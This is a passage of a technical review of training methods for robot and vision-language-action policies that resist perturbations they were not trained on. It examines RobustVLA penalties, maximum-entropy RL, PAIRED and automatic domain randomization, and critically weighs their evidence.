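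The ordinary policy's score of zero is hard to interpret, so this result may be weaker evidence of transfer from moved objects to a failed camera than it looks. With all its cameras working, the ordinary policy picked and placed well when the fruit was near the middle of the table but failed every time when the fruit was elsewhere. Huang and colleagues don't say where the fruit was in the camera test. If it was spread across the table, the ordinary policy would have failed anyway, and the test would show only that the other policy could still work about half the time with a camera missing. A fairer comparison would keep the fruit near the middle, where both policies succeed with all their cameras, and blank out each camera in turn.

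## Training methods that do not fix the perturbation type in advance

Retraining a policy against changes in lighting, pushes or displaced objects requires guessing what will go wrong. When a different perturbation occurs, retraining has usually helped less, and it has made some policies worse. Other methods train for a general property instead, such as actions that change gradually with the input or the ability to do a task in several ways. But each property helps against only some perturbations, so each method still has an implicit perturbation set.

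### Penalising sharp reactions

An error e in what a robot senses changes its command by at most L|e|, so one option is to train for a small L. Hongyin Zhang, Shuo Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA: Robustness-Aware Reinforcement Post-Training*, do this for OpenVLA-OFT. (Their method shares its name with that of Guo and colleagues but is a different one.) They fine-tune the VLA with reinforcement learning and add two penalties to the usual loss:

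L_PPO + α E‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖² + β E‖μ_new(s) − μ_old(s)‖².

The first penalty, the Jacobian term, is large when a small change in the input s would greatly change the probability of the chosen action. The researchers cap it so that a few extreme cases don't dominate. The second, called action smoothness, compares the policy's average action before and after a training update. It stops the policy from changing too quickly during training but, despite its name, doesn't make the arm move more smoothly.

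They justify both terms with an upper bound on how far the policy's return can fall below an expert's. The bound is proportional to

ε₀ + Σδᵢ + λε + σ√d,

where ε₀ is the policy's initial distance from the expert, δᵢ is how far update i moves it, λ is its sensitivity to its input, ε is the size of the sensing error, and σ is the size of random noise in each of d action dimensions. The Jacobian term lowers λ and the smoothness term lowers the δᵢ. But a policy that never updates has Σδᵢ = 0, so apart from any change in λ, every update loosens the bound, even one that improves the policy. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the attempt. If errors grow by 5% per step, that factor is about 17,000 after 200 steps. The bound is therefore a reason to try the penalties rather than a useful guarantee.

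The perturbation set here consists of small changes in the VLA's internal representation. Computing the gradient at the pixels would have taken too much memory, so the method computes it on the vectors that the language model produces from the input. A dimmer lamp may move those vectors slightly and a rotated camera may move them far, but the penalty only controls how the policy reacts to small changes in them.

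| Success on LIBERO | Five image changes, average | Action noise, average | Image rotation and action noise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6% | 53.5% | 69.5% |
| RIPT-VLA (reinforcement learning without the penalties) | 80.8% | 50.5% | 78.2% |
| With both penalties | 82.5% | 54.8% | 78.7% |
| With both penalties and a noise curriculum | 82.2% | 54.7% | 82.1% |

In the joint test, RIPT-VLA already achieved most of the improvement over OpenVLA-OFT. The penalties added half a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 2,000 attempts, and the curriculum added another 3.4 points. The new method also used ten rewards that RIPT-VLA lacked, including some for gentle joint movements. However, the researchers report that removing either penalty lowered success on the Goal suite under the joint perturbation.

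The paper's transfer experiment moved a policy from the Goal suite to new tasks with image rotation and action noise. After a little practice, success rose by 8 points on opening a drawer and by 16 on placing a bowl, while RIPT-VLA got worse. The experiment tests transfer to new tasks but does not clearly test transfer to new kinds of perturbation, because the policies trained under image and action noise and the paper does not describe any of the tested perturbation families as held out. It leaves changed dynamics and external disturbances to future work.

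Korkmaz's Atari experiments are more informative about perturbation types left out of training, because policies trained to limit the effect of small pixel changes were more sensitive to a brighter screen.

### Keeping several ways of doing a task

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. It maximises

E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ)) ],

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, and α sets how much variety is worth.

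The hard and light grips from the earlier example show why this might help. They score equally under the minimax objective, but the entropy bonus favours choosing between them at random. This mixed policy still succeeds 80% of the time with the dry bowl, and it would succeed 40% of the time with either the wet bowl or the thin plastic one. A policy that always uses the same grip fails completely with one of those two bowls.

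Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a version of this. For an attempt of T steps with positive rewards, they define a pessimistic reward

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a),

where the last term is the randomness of the next state. Maximum-entropy training on r̄ then maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return, measured with r, over a set of changed dynamics. With p for the original transition probabilities and p̃ for the changed ones, the set contains every p̃ for which the expected value of

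Σₜ log ∬ p(s′ | sₜ, a) / p̃(s′ | sₜ, a) da ds′

is at most a budget ε. The adversary can spend this budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine show that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so more varied behaviour gives a larger set.

In their one-dimensional example, the adversary makes the random noise in the movement √2 times as large and also shifts every movement by β. This perturbation is in the set if β²/2 + 5.65 ≤ ε. The set therefore includes shifts of up to 1 when ε is 6.15 and up to 2 when ε is 7.65.

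The ratio p/p̃ is infinite wherever the new dynamics p̃ rule out a transition that was possible under the original dynamics p. The theorem therefore doesn't cover solid obstacles, although Eysenbach and Levine use an obstacle to introduce the idea. The proof also requires some randomness in every transition, which a deterministic simulator lacks. Most users train on r itself, so the guarantee they get applies to a different reward.

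The experiments went better than the theory requires. None of the perturbations below appeared in training:

- A simulated arm pushed a puck to a goal. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, the ordinary policy almost always hit it, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around.
- They moved the puck 20 steps into an attempt. Only the policy with the largest α withstood the larger displacements.
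- In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when it was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.
- With changed body masses, a large α did at least about as well as the two methods of Tessler and colleagues.

All of these change the physical task. Variety in actions does not particularly help a policy recognise a bowl under glare. If the policy misjudges where the bowl is, all its routes may lead to the wrong place.

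Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about what entropy covers. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, they show that regularising the policy, for example with an entropy bonus, is exactly equivalent to robustness against changes in the reward with the dynamics held fixed. For the plain entropy bonus, the equivalent set of rewards is strange, because it contains only rewards at least ln(1/π(a)) higher than the original for each action a. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy gives a more natural set, in which an adversary can lower the reward of actions that the new policy takes more often than the reference policy does. If the reference policy takes an action 10% of the time and the new one 40%, the adversary can lower its reward by up to ln 4, or about 1.4.

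To cover changed dynamics as well, Derman and colleagues subtract

‖π_s‖(α_r + α_P γ‖v‖)

from the value of each state s. Here α_r and α_P are the allowed sizes of the changes in reward and dynamics, and v lists the values of all states. The norm ‖π_s‖ is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and about 0.71 if it splits evenly between two, so variety helps here too. The second term is the new one, and no ordinary entropy bonus contains it. The set is somewhat too large, since it includes "probabilities" that don't add up to 1, which makes the guarantee pessimistic.

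This method was trained on three small control tasks with fixed physics, then tested with properties such as mass and gravity changed. It did about as well as a standard robust method, which took roughly nine times as long per update. Both did better than ordinary training, except when the mass of a balanced pole changed, in which case all three did about the same.

### Shifting the next state

Extra mass, a slippery floor and a worn motor all leave the robot somewhere slightly different at the next moment. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, train against that difference directly, without naming its cause. When their method estimates the future return from the next state s′, an adversary first moves s′ by a small δ:

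target = r + γQ(s′ + δ, a′), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For example, a 10 kg cart driven with 70 N accelerates at 7 m/s², or at 5 m/s² when it carries a 4 kg load. Over a hundredth of a second, the load leaves the cart 0.02 m/s slower. A set that allows shifts of that size also covers a push, a slope or extra friction with the same effect. If training found the true minimax solution, the policy would achieve at least its worst-case return under every change in dynamics that such shifts can reproduce.

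Stanton and colleagues tested the policies on five simulated robots with scaled masses and friction, neither of which had varied in training. The adversarial policies kept a high return over a wider range on the hopper, the walker and the four-legged ant, and lost little performance on the original task. They showed no such gain on the half-cheetah or the humanoid. A simple linear adversary worked more consistently than either random noise or an adversary that followed the gradient of Q. The researchers suspect the gradient leads to states where Q is wrong rather than to states that are bad for the robot.

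Their baseline, soft actor-critic, is a maximum-entropy method, but it was still brittle, and the hopper's return dropped sharply on a more slippery floor. An ordinary entropy bonus may therefore not be enough, which is consistent with Eysenbach and Levine, who found robustness only with a large α.

The size of the shifts, ε, still had to be chosen. The best value overall was e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The experiments comparing sizes used the same changes in mass and friction as the main tests, so tuning may partly explain the results for unseen changes, even though nobody specified the type of change in advance. As a fairer rule, Stanton and colleagues suggest using the largest ε that doesn't noticeably hurt performance in the original task.

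### Generating environments that are hard but possible

A minimax adversary that controls the environment has an easy way to win: it can make the task impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace the worst-case return with the worst-case regret,

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where θ describes the environment and U is the return. In an impossible environment every policy gets the same return, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by creating it. Suppose that policy A succeeds 90% of the time with a dry bowl and 80% with a wet one, and policy B 50% and 40%. If the set also contains a bowl glued to the table, both policies have a robust value of zero. If no policy does better than A, then A's largest regret is 0 and B's is 40 points, so minimax regret picks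 A.

Nobody knows the best possible return in each environment, so PAIRED estimates it with a second policy, the antagonist. A generator builds an environment and both policies attempt it. The regret is the antagonist's best return minus the main policy's average return. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the main policy learns to reduce it.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the main policy, the main policy minimises worst-case regret. They also prove that if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, a policy that minimises worst-case regret also does so, provided that rewards vary less within the successes and within the failures than the gap between the two groups. They don't prove that training reaches the equilibrium,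 and both results cover only environments that the generator can produce. If those environments include no wet or thin bowl, the hard grip and the light one have the same regret in all of them, so minimax regret can't distinguish the two policies.

In one experiment, an adversary applied torques to the joints of a simulated hopper during training, and the researchers then tested the policies with changed mass and friction. Policies trained with PAIRED performed better than those trained with minimax. But the researchers had removed the limits on the minimax adversary partway through training, after which it drove the hopper's reward to zero. A minimax adversary with well-chosen limits would have been a stronger baseline.

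The other experiments used mazes. The generator placed a start, a goal and obstacles on a grid, and the researchers tested the policies on mazes they had designed by hand:

| Success in unseen mazes | PAIRED | Minimax | Random obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The differences are large for 50 attempts per method, though PAIRED still failed in most of its attempts. The mazes were new arrangements of familiar blocks, so the results show transfer within one kind of perturbation.

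Later work found the training environments in other ways. In 2021, Minqi Jiang and coauthors drew them at random and trained only on those with high estimated regret, and in 2022 Jack Parker-Holder and coauthors made small edits to such environments to produce harder ones. In 2024, Michael Beukman and coauthors addressed regret that training can't eliminate. If the goal is hidden behind one of two identical doors, a policy that can't see it will sometimes choose wrongly, while an antagonist that has practised in that environment will not. Training can keep returning to such environments and neglect others where the policy could still improve. Their refinement keeps the policy's behaviour in those environments and continues to reduce regret in the rest.

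Zhao and colleagues already apply a crude form of this idea to robots by giving no credit to scenes where the VLA fails every attempt.

### Training on ever wider ranges

A designer can also vary as many things as possible, as widely as the policy can handle. OpenAI did this for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe. Their automatic domain randomization (ADR) starts from a single simulated environment and gives every parameter, such as friction or cube size, its own range. The ranges then grow as follows:

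1. ADR picks one parameter, sets it to the edge of its range and draws the others at random.
2. It records how well the policy does there.
3. Once it has enough results for that edge, it widens the range if the average is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one.

The parameters included gravity, motor delays, sensor noise and, for the separate vision network, lighting and camera positions. Small random neural networks also disturbed the hand, in place of the trained adversary that Pinto and colleagues used. To measure breadth, the researchers average the logarithm of the ranges' widths. On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, they counted successes in a row up to a maximum of 50:

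| Training | Breadth | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | −0.35 or less | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies trained on wider ranges also trained for longer, so most comparisons in the table cannot separate the two effects. Only the policy with hand-chosen ranges and the ADR policy labelled "large" trained for the same time with the same settings. The ADR ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide, and the ADR policy had about five times as many successes on the real hand. With ten trials each, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better.

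OpenAI also filmed the hand working on the cube in a rubber glove, with fingers tied together, and while someone prodded it with a plush giraffe. It could still do most of the moves, though not as well as usual. The training hadn't simulated prodding with a giraffe, but it had included altered friction and random forces, so the prodding was less unfamiliar than it looks. The demonstration also had no comparison policy, so it can't show that the hand coped because its training was broad.

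ADR chooses how far each parameter varies, but people still choose the parameters. It also tests the limit of only one parameter's range at a time, so it gives little evidence of how a policy handles several extremes at once. The noise curriculum of Hongyin Zhang and colleagues applies a similar rule to a VLA, raising the noise when success passes 80% and lowering it when success falls below 60%. With 12 rounds and steps of 0.02, action noise could reach only about 0.22 in training. At a noise level of 0.3, the resulting policy succeeded in 21.8% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, which is no clear gain beyond the trained range.

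*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trains an image classifier against any change that keeps an image within a small LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS compares the two images' activations inside a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The allowed changes therefore include slight warping, recolouring and noise. When tested on five kinds of attack that it had not trained on, the classifier got more than twice as many images right under all five as the next best defence did. Applying this method to robots would need more care, because moving a bowl two centimetres can leave the image looking almost the same while changing the correct action.

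### Whether these methods avoid choosing a set

Training methods that do not fix the perturbation type in advance still involve a choice about which perturbations to prepare for. For example, a robot trained only with dry bowls has no evidence about whether the next unusual bowl will be wet or thin, and no fixed grip suits both. Maximum-entropy training hedges between the two, which is also a choice, and a poor one if almost every unusual bowl is wet. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards, there is some reward for which maximum-entropy training produces the optimal robust policy for that set. But the proof builds that reward from the robust policy itself, so somebody has to choose the set and solve the robust problem first.

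An implicit set is also harder to inspect. Anyone can check whether a lamp's height falls outside a stated range, but finding out whether a rotated camera causes only a small change in a VLA's internal vectors requires measuring that change, and the answer may differ after retraining.

Some sets of perturbations are much easier to choose well than others. A designer who lists pushes may overlook heavy loads. If the designer instead allows any small shift in the next state, they have to guess only how large the shifts will be, and that one guess covers loads, slopes and worn motors. The gains on the hopper, walker and ant support this, but the half-cheetah and humanoid results show that the guess about size can still be wrong.

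OpenAI's policy had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues argue that with enough variety in training, such a policy learns to identify what kind of environment it is in and adjust. For example, a robot that detects a bowl slipping can tighten its grip, so it doesn't need to choose the right grip beforehand. It may therefore withstand perturbations that no designer listed, but only if it can detect and correct them in time, which it can't do if its first squeeze crushes a thin plastic bowl.

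I find this reply convincing for physical disturbances, which share an equation of motion and therefore a common scale. It is weaker for images and instructions, which have no such scale and where a small change can alter the right action. None of these robot experiments trained a policy only on physical changes and tested it on visual ones, or the reverse. In a good test, someone outside the project would choose both physical and visual perturbations after training had finished.
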